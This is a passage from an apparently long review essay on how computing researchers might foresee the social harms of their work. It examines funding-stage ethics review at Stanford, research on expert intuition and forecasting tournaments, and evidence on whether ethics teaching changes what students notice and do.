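Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, classified about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and found that 12% had a research question about society or ethics. The share of societal content rose and fell over the period without a clear trend. This is only indirect evidence about the conference rules, because the conferences asked authors to consider the effects of their work, not to change its subject.

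### Stanford's condition for funding

Bernstein and colleagues wanted researchers to consider the social consequences of their work before making their main decisions. Their Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, therefore takes place when researchers apply for funding. It started with grants from Stanford's institute for AI research, which does not release the funds until the review is complete.

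Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then propose principles that anyone in their field could use to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design follows them. Bernstein and colleagues added the request for principles after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

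The institute first judges the proposals on their scientific merit and sends those it wants to fund to a review panel. Two professors read each one, usually one who knows the broad field and one from elsewhere in the university. The first panels included philosophers, historians, anthropologists and sociologists as well as computer scientists. Each reader writes comments and rates the proposal from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned), and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. The panel clears some projects straight away and asks the other applicants to respond, in writing or at a meeting, until it is satisfied. It can advise against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

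One team proposed to build AI tutors meant to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that a program rewarded when students stay could do best by concentrating on those who would probably stay anyway and neglecting those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The panel also asked whether the tutors would give schools an excuse to replace teachers. The team promised to work with experts on equality in education and to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present.

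In its first year, the review covered six proposals for large grants and 35 for small ones. The panel asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported every proposal. It raised at least one new ethical issue in 26 of the 35 small projects, including 18 that it cleared without requiring an answer. Evidently, professors from other departments could read a short proposal and see problems that the applicants had missed or left out.

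In a survey afterwards, all the researchers who replied were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Interviews suggested a smaller effect. Four of 16 interviewees could name a specific change they had made, one of whom was thinking of making privacy the main question of a project about buildings. Six more expected the review to shape their work later. Another said the panel's points concerned data collection, which was already over.

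These results depend on what researchers said soon after the review, when many projects had hardly begun, and a third of those invited did not answer the survey. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge these limits. It is also unclear how much effect some of the promises will have. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work recognised that oppressive employers might use them to monitor staff. When the panel asked for safeguards, the researchers first explained how they would protect their data, then agreed to describe the privacy features in every paper they published. These descriptions may influence other engineers, but an employer could ignore them.

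Most interviewees thought the panel should be able to turn down an especially harmful proposal, but several engineers feared that it would start to weigh social benefit against scientific merit, or stop people studying important questions. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers remain free to seek money elsewhere. That reply would no longer be convincing if most funders adopted the same rule.

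In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw on five years of running the review to urge the US National Science Foundation, a major public funder, to encourage similar reflection. The review's survival suggests that a university can run such a scheme without widespread opposition from its professors, but it does not show that their later projects did less harm.

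### Foresight or only text

The 2020 NeurIPS rule is the closest thing to a test of requiring researchers to consider social consequences without giving them a method, and many of the resulting statements had no further effect. The Stanford review appears to have done better, but it differed in so many ways that the cause is uncertain. Researchers wrote their statements earlier, reviewers replied to them, and funding depended on the review.

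Several Stanford interviewees also asked for examples, training or more specific questions, and one complained that the panel raised concerns without indicating how serious they were. This could support the case for better methods, but Bernstein and colleagues had the impression that many of those who wanted more material had not spent time on what was already there. In the template trial, the interns had a usable form, but most would not fill it in again unprompted. A requirement gives people a reason to fill in a form, and they will find it harder to get by with platitudes if the form is good.

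Defenders of requirements reply that even a weak statement starts a habit. Ninety per cent of the NeurIPS authors wrote something, including three-quarters of the theorists, whom the conference had largely excused. Some of the 50 authors surveyed said that thinking through the consequences was the most valuable part. At Stanford, a medical researcher said the review had "started that spark in me". An engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology, because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel.

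The interviews by Do and colleagues are less encouraging, since academics who already faced such requirements had not formed the habit of considering harm before anyone asked them to. Researchers can also get into the habit of writing the same safe paragraph every year. To find out which habit forms, somebody would have to follow the same researchers for several years, as Nishi and colleagues did with papers.

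All of these schemes rely on obligation. None rewards a researcher for foreseeing a harm well, for example by counting it towards a job or a promotion, although the interviewees' complaint was the lack of reward.

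## The case for experience

Rules can require researchers to look for consequences, but those who have never seen a project go wrong may not know what to look for. Some researchers think people learn this mainly by releasing work and seeing what happens. The doctoral student whose language demonstration drew more than a million hostile inputs told Do and colleagues that it is "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong without seeing how" a program behaves in the real world. A postdoc said she had been too optimistic about her work until it had an effect she did not foresee.

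The argument is that experienced people can draw on past cases they remember. Someone who has watched strangers attack one public demonstration expects them to attack the next, and plans for it without a checklist. A beginner has to work out that possibility from scratch and may never think of it.

Thirteen of the 20 academics had changed a later decision after an unintended consequence. Some of these changes only repaired a program that had just caused trouble, which isn't foresight. An associate professor gave the clearest example of a lesson that carried over to other work. Users had found one of her projects "deeply offensive", which she traced to a lack of diversity in her team. She then worked with more diverse teams and involved future users in the design.

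Even so, none of the 13 routinely looked for consequences, and 20 interviews cannot show whether the more experienced researchers foresaw more. Studies of other occupations give a better idea of when experience improves judgment.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Much of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's research showed how intuitive judgments go wrong, while much of Gary Klein's examined experts whose intuitions were good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreements and found that they agreed on most points.

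When Klein studied the commanders of firefighting crews, he expected them to compare only two options before acting, but they usually considered just one. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another option only if they could not fix the first. This worked because they had learned patterns from more than a decade of real and imagined fires, such as the signs that a house is about to collapse. Chess masters rely on the same skill and can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Kahneman and Klein describe such intuition as simply recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of earlier cases and the expert recalls the answer.

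Kahneman's formative experience was less flattering. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt he knew each one well enough to predict how he would do. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions. Picking stocks fails the first, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it. Kahneman and Klein judged that long-range political forecasting fails it too. The psychologist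 Philip Tetlock had found that highly educated specialists were no better at such forecasting than untrained people who read newspapers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. The patients fell ill because he was infecting them, and each new case seemed to confirm his gift.

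### What researchers see of their own effects

Some effects of computing research are regular enough to learn. Strangers try to break public demonstrations, and some people will use almost any tool that alters photographs to make sexual images. A researcher who has seen this happen can recognise early when a new project is open to the same misuse. Other effects depend on circumstances the researcher cannot observe, such as whether a programmer who needs money has an idea like Alberto's. So the first condition holds for only some consequences.

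The second condition is harder to meet. A fire commander learns within minutes whether the roof held, but DeepNude appeared more than two years after the Berkeley team's research. Such lessons are also rare. As an invented example, if a researcher finished three projects a year and eventually heard of serious harm from one in 20, that would be one lesson roughly every seven years. The next project might also use a different technology. Many doctoral students would graduate before they had learned of any serious harm from their work.

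Researchers mostly hear nothing about the social consequences of their work. The people it harms may be silent only because they don't know of the laboratory, like the women in DeepNude's pictures. But a researcher who has published 20 papers without a complaint may conclude that the work is harmless. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that financial analysts, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get on their long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and the description fits research at least as well.

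A researcher's real skills may make this worse. Kahneman and Klein point out that most experts are good at some parts of their job and not at others. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at recognising signs of fraud. A professor of computer vision finds out fairly quickly whether a method works, because the experiment succeeds or fails. Twenty years of this builds skill and justified confidence, but it doesn't teach the professor to predict who will misuse the method. The professor may feel confident about that too, since people can't reliably tell a skilled hunch from an unskilled one. Students who assume that their adviser has thought of the dangers are relying on a skill the adviser may never have had a chance to learn.

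Learning from consequences also raises a moral problem, because someone has to suffer them first. Firefighters learn from fires that would have burned anyway, but researchers who learn by releasing software may cause the harm they learn from.

### Experience and ethical decisions

If experience alone improved judgment, scientists further along in their careers should make better decisions about ethical problems. *Sensemaking Approach to Ethics Instruction* (Mumford, 2009) describes a test that Mumford's group at Oklahoma could use to check this. People read realistic, ambiguous situations from their own field and choose the best two responses from a list.

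In a sample item for social scientists, a young psychologist studying aggression in schoolchildren suspects that those with certain genes are more easily affected by violence on television. He needs a cheek swab from each child but worries that a detailed consent form will put parents off. The eight options include listing every risk however trivial, mentioning the minor risks alongside the benefits, and playing the risks down. The group rated each option for how ethical it was and for the strategy behind it. "Anticipating consequences" is one of seven strategies, which also include seeking help and questioning one's own judgment.

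Mumford and his colleagues compared the ethical decisions of doctoral students in the health, biological and social sciences, taking account of the students' experience. The biological and social scientists did better than the health scientists. Among the health scientists, those with more experience decided less ethically. The differences seemed to come from the strategies the students used to decide.

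This result counts against the view that time in a profession is enough, but it has limits. Doctoral students differ in experience by only a few years, so the study cannot show what 20 years would do. The test also mostly concerns conduct during research. The sample item involves a genetic marker for aggression, which an insurer or a school might one day use against the children who carry it, but the question is about the wording of a form.

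One possible reason for the decline is that people also learn from bad examples. In an early trial of the test with 102 graduate students, those who had met more ethical problems in their work scored lower on some parts, with correlations ranging from 0.02 to −0.52. Less careful students may get into more trouble, so the correlations do not show that exposure lowered the scores. But Mumford, Waples and colleagues (2009), in *Exposure to unethical career events*, observe that many efforts to improve integrity are implicitly designed to keep people away from unethical events, which would make little sense if all experience were beneficial.

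A study outside the research profession also found no benefit from experience. *Occupational Therapists' Ethical Reasoning*, a doctoral dissertation, compared beginning students, final-stage students and practising therapists, with 389 usable sets of answers. The groups did not differ reliably on a general test of moral reasoning or on a test about dilemmas in their own profession, and scores were not related to age. Both tests describe the dilemma to the participant, so they would not show whether therapists had become quicker to notice problems at work.

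### Four years of forecasting

Forecasting tournaments allow a cleaner comparison between experience and training, because every prediction eventually turns out right or wrong. After American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, they set up a research agency that sponsored a series of these tournaments. Chang, Chen and colleagues, including Tetlock, analysed four of them, held between 2011 and 2015, in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016).

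Each tournament lasted about nine months and had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The forecasters were volunteers with an average age of about 40, and two-thirds had some graduate education. They chose which questions to answer, could change their forecasts at any time, and could see how they ranked. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive training.

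The training took less than an hour. Its main lesson was to begin with a comparison class, by asking how often similar events have happened before. Chang and colleagues apply this to Iraq. When it was invaded, about 26 of the world's 194 countries, or 13%, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the Middle East, three of 18 did, or 17%. Iraq's past use of chemical weapons was a good reason to estimate higher, but an analyst who started from 17% would have needed strong evidence to end up nearly certain. The researchers found no record that the analysts had considered such figures.

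Trainees also learned to average independent estimates, use statistical models where they existed, change a forecast in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases. In the first year, a separate group learned to challenge assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, which is closer to what many ethics exercises ask for. Later versions of the training added advice on politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want.

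The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The calculation takes the probability the forecaster gave each possible outcome, subtracts 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it did not, squares each result, and adds up the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty about the wrong outcome scores 2, so lower is better.

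Suppose a question about a missile test stays open for 60 days. A forecaster gives a 60% chance of a test for the first 40 days, then raises it to 90% for the last 20, and the test takes place. On each of the first 40 days the score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32. On each of the last 20 it is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02, so the average over the 60 days is 0.22. If there had been no test, the same forecasts would have scored 1.02. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 whether or not there is a test.

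| Tournament | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The trained forecasters were more accurate than the untrained ones every year. The improvement was modest, but it came from less than an hour of instruction and lasted through the end of each tournament. In the first year, the group trained to use scenarios did as well as the group trained in probability.

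A previous year in the tournament made no significant difference to forecasters' scores. In 2012–13, untrained returning forecasters scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. The next year, returning forecasters did slightly worse than newcomers, at 0.36 against 0.33. The comparison is a little unfair to returning forecasters, because each year the organisers moved the top 2% into a separate elite group. Some of the 2013 newcomers had also already forecast for rival teams in the same programme. But if a year of forecasting with a visible ranking had taught people a great deal, the scores should still have shown some improvement.

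Forecasters who practised in a more focused way, by returning to the same question and revising their answer more often, were more accurate in all four years, after allowing for training and ability, though the link was weaker in the last two. This is less convincing than the result for training, because forecasters chose how often to revise, and the most motivated may have been more accurate anyway. Those who returned to a question after three months also had three more months of news. Still, training and practice seem to have worked together. Trained forecasters revised more, and in 2011–12 and 2013–14 this accounted for part of their advantage.

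In the last tournament, trained forecasters reported which lessons they had used. Those who cited comparison classes made the most accurate forecasts. The political lessons brought no measurable gain, although most of the questions were about politics. Forecasters who scored well on tests of reasoning and numeracy were more accurate with or without training. But all the factors together, including training, practice and ability, explained only 10% to 20% of the differences between forecasters.

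The tournaments suggest that years of experience are a poor measure of what people have learned, and that some of what an expert knows can be taught in a short lesson. But they differ from research in two ways. Their questions had deadlines within months, whereas the consequences of a paper may take years to appear. More importantly, the organisers wrote the questions, and for researchers the hard part is thinking of them. A computer scientist who asks whether people will use an image tool to make fake nudes can probably give a sensible answer.

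### Getting the practice sooner

Much of this suggests that researchers would foresee consequences better if they saw many cases, learned how each one turned out, and had a reason to compare the outcomes with what they had expected. Few researchers get this experience by chance, but a department could arrange much of it.

One way to pass on experience is to find out what experienced people know and teach it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and worked out which signs they were responding to. Some of these were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Another team checked the signs with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into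 a course for new staff.

Computing researchers could answer similar questions about projects that went wrong, such as what the first sign of trouble was and who noticed it. Do and colleagues suggest that conferences invite short reports on projects that researchers changed or cancelled after discovering a consequence, and that digital libraries let authors add lessons to their published papers.

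Catalogues of past harm can supply many more cases than one career does, but they leave out the projects where nothing went wrong. The tournaments make clear that a comparison class has to include those projects too. If 30 of the last 200 image tools led to serious abuse, the starting estimate for the next one is 15%, but a catalogue would list only the 30. A researcher who learned only from the catalogue might conclude that every project ends badly, or might stop believing the warnings. Reports of ordinary projects, with a note a few years later on what people did with them, would be very useful.

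Advisers could pass on their experience faster if they explained it. Students who pick up a field's norms only by spending time in it learn them slowly and miss the reasons behind them. An adviser who rejects an idea because of its harmful uses could describe the earlier case that informed the decision, so the student can learn from it too. Students should still hear other opinions, because confidence is a poor guide to whether an adviser is right.

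Some of what looks like foresight in senior people comes from knowing a wider range of people. *Biomedical Scientists' Perceptions of Ethical and Social Implications* reports that faculty were more likely than trainees to say they would consult a bioethicist about a societal issue. It suggests that this is because faculty meet more people outside their discipline, for example on committees, while junior staff may feel they have to check with the head of the laboratory first. A department can give students such contacts early in their careers. The postdoc who had once been too optimistic volunteered for her university's ethics board, where she saw problems that many people run into. An accessibility researcher's group learned a lot from a colleague with a disability, whose experience they could not have gained by working longer.

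Mid-career researchers can practise on their own projects with Klein's premortem, which takes only a few minutes. A team describes its plan, then imagines that the project has ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. The leader reads out a reason first, then the others read theirs. People think of more criticisms when they take the failure as certain, and junior members don't look disloyal for explaining a disaster when they have been told to. A team about to release an image tool could imagine that the disaster happened to strangers rather than to the project, and ask what the newspapers reported.

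The premortem helps the team think of the questions, and the tournaments suggest what to do next. The team could turn its two or three most serious answers into dated predictions, such as a 20% chance that somebody will publish a version for undressing people within a year. It would revise its estimates as people began to use the tool, then check the outcomes when the dates came. Most of the predictions would have to be about the first months, such as who copies the code and what they build with it, because researchers can learn from those within a normal career. Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no reason to expect this practice to improve anyone's predictions of effects ten years away.

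## Whether ethics teaching changes what people notice and do

Ethics courses have no equivalent of the scores that every prediction in the forecasting tournaments eventually received. Most evaluators rely on what students say about themselves, some test students' reasoning, and very few look at what students later do. These measures can disagree, because a student can leave a course interested in ethics and still miss the next problem, or notice it and say nothing, as the junior researcher working on face-swapping software did.

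### The size of the effects

Evaluators use many different tests, so comparing courses requires putting the results on one scale. A common choice is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If students who took no ethics course average 60 points on a test, students who took one average 64.2, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 4.2 divided by 10, or 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.42 means the average student who took the course does better than about 66% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the course had no effect.

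In 2009, Alison Antes, Mumford and others pooled 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences and found an effect size (d) of 0.42. They called such teaching "at best moderately effective". Business ethics courses did worse. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) concludes that they had minimal impact on perceptions, behaviour or awareness, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), gives their average d as 0.29.

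Antes and her co-authors also compared types of programme. Students gained more when they practised on realistic cases, which supports the way Harvard and Toronto teach. But separate seminars did better than teaching inside existing courses, which raises doubts about embedded ethics. The comparison is not decisive, since it predates Harvard's programme by several years and nobody assigned courses to a format at random. Professors who set up separate seminars may simply have been keener on teaching ethics.

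In 2017 Logan Watts, Mumford and others repeated the meta-analysis with 66 studies and 10,069 participants. They found larger effects and concluded that teaching had improved. It may have, but pooling more studies does not remove biases that the studies share. Schwitzgebel points out that evaluators usually want their own course to succeed, students tend to guess what the evaluator hopes to find, and disappointing results often go unpublished.

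An invented example shows how much the last of these biases could matter. Suppose ethics courses had no effect, and 100 teachers each compared 40 students who had taken one with 40 who had not. By chance, about half the teachers would find that the students who had taken the course did better, by an average d of about 0.18. If only those teachers published, a meta-analysis of their papers would report a benefit more than half as large as the one for business courses. Schwitzgebel finds it striking that the published effects are so small despite these biases.

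### Interest and confidence

Embedded modules, the short ethics lessons inside technical courses, show their strongest results in students' self-reports. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, 85% of students in Harvard's pilot agreed that the ethics session had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* reports gains in Northeastern students' moral attitudes and in their belief that they were prepared for ethical problems at work.

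Toronto has the longest series of measurements, which the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises. Diane Horton and others began with two modules in a second programming course. Afterwards, students reported more interest in ethics and technology, and more confidence in identifying, raising and discussing ethical issues.

The team then studied students who took modules in several courses. The first module again raised students' confidence, but more modules in the same term did not raise it further. Scores fell between terms, and a module in the next term returned them to their earlier level. Horton and her colleagues concluded that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to sustain the benefit.

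This result only partly fits the expectation of the Harvard team, who thought the effect would build up from course to course. The Toronto students needed repeated teaching to stay at the same level, but more teaching did not raise that level. The scale may be partly responsible, because a student who already agrees strongly with a statement cannot show further progress. Good teaching could even lower some scores if students discover that ethical questions are harder than they had thought.

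In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed a wider group. They gave the final version of a questionnaire they designed about ethics in computing to 464 people in the United States with a computing education, more than half of them undergraduates. They also asked whether each person had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. The table shows the link between having taken a course and each belief, after allowing for age, gender, ethnicity and student status. A value of 0 means no link, and 1 would be a very strong one.

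| Belief | Link with having taken a course |
|---|---|
| I can recognise and discuss ethical problems in computing | 0.30 |
| Workplaces respond when employees raise concerns | 0.27 |
| Technology can solve any problem | 0.17 |
| Software engineers should learn about ethics | 0.11 |
| Designers should involve marginalised groups | 0.08 (possibly chance) |

The strongest links are with confidence, which is not always justified. People who score higher on the second belief may be too optimistic, since a manager threatened to fire the engineer who objected to the flood insurance software. The third belief, which Padiyath and colleagues call techno-solutionism, is worse for foresight. One of its statements is that the right techniques can always correct biases in a dataset, and people who believe that have little reason to look for harm. They may have learned this from courses that present ethics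 as a set of technical puzzles. Harvard's module on fairness, by contrast, teaches students that some definitions of fairness conflict whatever technique they use.

The researchers did not decide who took a course, so the links may have other causes. People who are optimistic about technology may be more likely to choose an ethics course or to attend a university that requires one. The question was also about a dedicated course, so the answers provide little evidence about embedded modules.

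*Impacts of Engineering Justice Curriculum* describes a social justice course for engineers that hardly changed their views. Afterwards, students were slightly less sure that engineering could solve social problems and slightly less interested in a job helping people. Their doubts may be realistic, but the teachers did not want them to lose interest.

*NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* (Roy and Edwards, 2023) surveyed 244 current and former holders of a prestigious American doctoral fellowship. Just over half worked in computing, and the rest in civil or environmental engineering. All had received formal ethics training, but 55% felt that mandatory training had left them unprepared to deal with ethical issues. The training was probably mostly about research integrity, so even researchers who have completed it may have had little practice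 in considering their work's effects on society.

### Noticing a problem

Noticing is harder to measure than confidence, because asking people about an ethical problem alerts them to it. Schwitzgebel describes a Finnish study from 2002 that came fairly close to measuring it. Liisa Myyry and Klaus Helkama gave 50 social psychology students 20 hours of ethics teaching. Before and after, the students read a 500-word story about child abuse and listed what somebody should consider when deciding whether to place the child in foster care. Their average score rose from 8.9 to 10.0 out of a possible 34.

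The improvement is small, and the comparison group was six students on a different course. The students also knew that they had a decision to make and what it was about, whereas researchers starting a project on image translation are not told that their work raises an ethical question.

In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (Horton, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the Toronto team studied students on industrial or research placements. They examined whether modules had helped the students recognise and deal with ethical issues at work, and whether the students had gone on to learn more about ethics by themselves. The results suggested that modules can have these effects, though the team says the question needs more study. According to the University of Toronto, these students had modules in only one or two courses.

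This is the most relevant evidence on computing students because it concerns real workplaces. But the students were reporting on themselves, and they could not report issues they had missed. Measuring the share they noticed would require an independent list of the issues in each workplace. Students who remember a module may also be more willing to call an ordinary disagreement an ethical issue, which would make them seem better at noticing such issues.

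Padiyath and colleagues also asked people with industry experience whether they had met ethical concerns at work. Those who valued ethics training were somewhat more likely to say yes (a link of 0.13), and taking a course was linked to valuing ethics training (0.11). If a course improved noticing only by making people value ethics training more, its effect would be roughly the product of the two links, 0.014, which is close to zero. A course could also work in other ways, such as by teaching people what to look for, but the published analysis does not directly compare noticing between people who had taken a course and people who had not.

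### Reasoning about a problem

In tests of moral reasoning, people read a description of a problem and then judge it. A common one, the Defining Issues Test, presents dilemmas such as whether to steal an overpriced drug to save one's spouse, and people rate how important various considerations are. In a study that Schwitzgebel reviews, researchers mailed a version to 1,092 American accountants. Those who had taken an ethics course in college scored about 8 points higher on a scale of 0 to 90. But only 16% of the accountants replied, and people who chose an ethics course might have scored higher without it.

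Another study compared two versions of a management class, one of which included extra teaching on ethics. Among 77 students, the extra teaching made no reliable difference to how acceptable they found conduct such as bribing foreign officials. A study this small could easily have missed a real effect. If the students were split evenly between the classes and the true effect was d = 0.28, the chance of a statistically significant result was less than one in four.

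The strongest reason for caution about ethics teaching comes from scientists' own training. Many American universities teach the responsible conduct of research (RCR), which covers matters such as data handling, authorship and the treatment of study participants. For *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research* (Antes, Wang and colleagues, 2010), researchers contacted more than 200 RCR instructors at 21 universities and medical schools. Forty instructors enrolled their courses, and 173 people from those courses completed a test of ethical decision-making.

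The course did not make participants' decisions more ethical, and their decisions about the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, got worse. Participants became better at recognising the circumstances of a problem and considering their own motives. But they became less likely to seek help or consider other people's perspectives, and more inclined to approve of deception, retaliation and avoiding personal responsibility.

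Although the courses dealt with research conduct, the declines matter for foresight because a computer scientist who wants to know how a program might harm strangers needs to consider their perspective and often to ask someone outside the field. Antes and colleagues suggest that the courses may have made people overconfident in their ability to handle problems, made them too sure of their own ethics, or taught them to avoid ethical problems instead of dealing with them. The instructors were volunteers and only about four people per course took part, so the result may not hold for RCR training in general. However, instructors who volunteer for an evaluation are probably not among the worst.

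Students may also ignore the theory they learn. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* describes a study in which students on a computing ethics course considered imaginary cases, such as choosing an application's privacy settings or meeting a deadline by releasing software that might have bugs. Large majorities often agreed, for example on making the highest privacy setting the default. Few students mentioned the ethical theories from the course, and their reasons depended more on how serious the case seemed, their personal history and their assumptions about users. They may have reached sensible answers without the theories, but the study gives teachers little reason to expect the theories to guide harder decisions.

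### What people do

In 2013 Schwitzgebel could find only two studies that set out to test directly whether university ethics teaching changes behaviour. In one, 230 business students searched for words in puzzles, threw away their sheets and reported their own scores, with small cash prizes for the best. The researchers retrieved the sheets and found that 16% of the students had claimed more words than they had circled. Students who had taken a required business ethics course were no less likely to do so overall. Some of the 16% may have found words without circling them, since they knew they would throw the sheets away.

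The other study paid business students for their reported scores on a trivia quiz. Students who had taken an ethics course inflated their scores as much as other students when the reports were anonymous, but less when they were not. The experimenters thought the course had taught students what people expected of them, but that the students had not adopted those standards as their own. The authors who dropped their concessions after ICLR rejected their papers behaved similarly.

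Schwitzgebel also reanalysed records from two universities that let students give to charity when they registered for classes. Philosophy students, who normally take several ethics classes, gave more often than others. But they did not give more as their studies went on, which suggests that philosophy attracts generous people rather than making them generous. He and a colleague had earlier found that professors who teach ethics behave no better than other professors.

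Eric Schwitzgebel later ran a stronger test with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, published in 2020. In four large philosophy classes, 1,332 students read an article and spent 50 minutes discussing either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the students who discussed meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. In both groups, 52% of larger purchases contained meat before the class. That share fell to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed the same among the others.

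This experiment weakens the claim that ethics teaching cannot change conduct, since it compared similar groups and used receipts instead of students' own accounts. However, the lesson dealt with one familiar choice that students make several times a week, and they could apply it at their next meal without anyone's permission. Computing researchers would have to recognise an ethical choice for themselves, perhaps years after the teaching, and might need an adviser or manager to agree before they could act on it.

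### Computing students looking for work

A job search gives computing graduates an early chance to act on their ethical views. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Mohamed Abdalla and others surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. They mainly analysed the 90 who were in their final year or had just finished. Nearly all attended universities that required some ethics teaching, as a separate course or within other courses.

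Respondents ranked six considerations by how much they mattered in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. Ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About two-thirds of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The survey then compared each person's concerns with the companies they had applied to. For example, someone who objected to military work but had applied to a company with military contracts saw details of those contracts and explained their thinking. Only 55% of people with such a conflict said they were now less likely to apply. Among those who would not change their minds, about a fifth put prestige and salary first, and about a fifth said no large company could avoid the practice they objected to. Others argued that somebody else would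 do the job anyway, which was also one of Alberto's reasons for releasing DeepNude.

Many of these students had little choice about where to work. One said they would take "an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness, and several said they applied everywhere because jobs were scarce. Abdalla and his co-authors do not blame ethics teaching for this, and suggest giving students alternatives, such as support for those who want public-interest work. Their point resembles the argument that engineers need the power to act on concerns as well as the ability to notice them.

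Students also underestimated each other's concern. For example, 30% were concerned or strongly concerned about their work serving military purposes, but they estimated that only 17% of the field were. On privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, but they estimated that only 1% of their colleagues were. A student who believes that nobody else minds will be reluctant to object. A teacher could correct this belief in a few minutes by showing a class its own anonymous answers.

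The survey shows that knowing about a harm often does not change a decision when money and a first job depend on it. It did not test whether students could foresee harms, because the researchers supplied the examples. It also cannot show how much worse, if at all, these students would have done without ethics teaching, because nearly all of them had received some. People who answer such surveys for no reward tend to be more socially engaged than average, so other students may rank ethics even lower.

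Research fellows were similarly unsure what they would do under pressure. In the survey by Roy and Edwards, 89% felt strongly about doing the right thing even if it hurt their careers, but only 31% said they would report a colleague they suspected of misconduct, and 61% did not know. Asked what they would do if an adviser pressed them to commit misconduct, 57% said they would refuse and 36% were unsure.

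### Training that carried over

A different kind of training offers some hope. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) taught business students in Paris to resist confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. This bias matters for foresight because researchers who hope their project will do good can easily find reasons to think so.

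The students played a computer game once, for 80 to 100 minutes. They acted as amateur detectives looking for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tend to bring out the bias. After each part, experts explained the bias, and players got feedback on their own mistakes and practised on new problems.

Between 6 and 49 days after the game sessions began, all the students worked on a case in an ordinary class. A different teacher set it, and nobody mentioned a connection with the game. Each student decided whether a motor racing team should start a race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and take a guaranteed loss. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and was inconclusive by itself. Another showed the races without a failure. Comparing the two made it clear that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold. The case was based on the decision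 to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986.

Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. The benefit had not clearly faded among students who had played at least six weeks earlier. Students' written reasons suggested that those who had played the game had searched less for support for their first idea. The case differed from anything in the game, so they had applied what they learned in a new setting, which psychologists call transfer.

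One limit of the experiment is that students chose their own sessions rather than being randomly assigned, and the trained group scored somewhat higher on a test of careful thinking. But the trained group's advantage on the case remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this. It also appeared among students who had played the training game within three days before or after the case, who should have been much alike. More seriously, most of the trained students still made the wrong choice, and nobody lost money or a publication by choosing well. Even so, the experiment shows that brief training can help people who don't know they are being tested.

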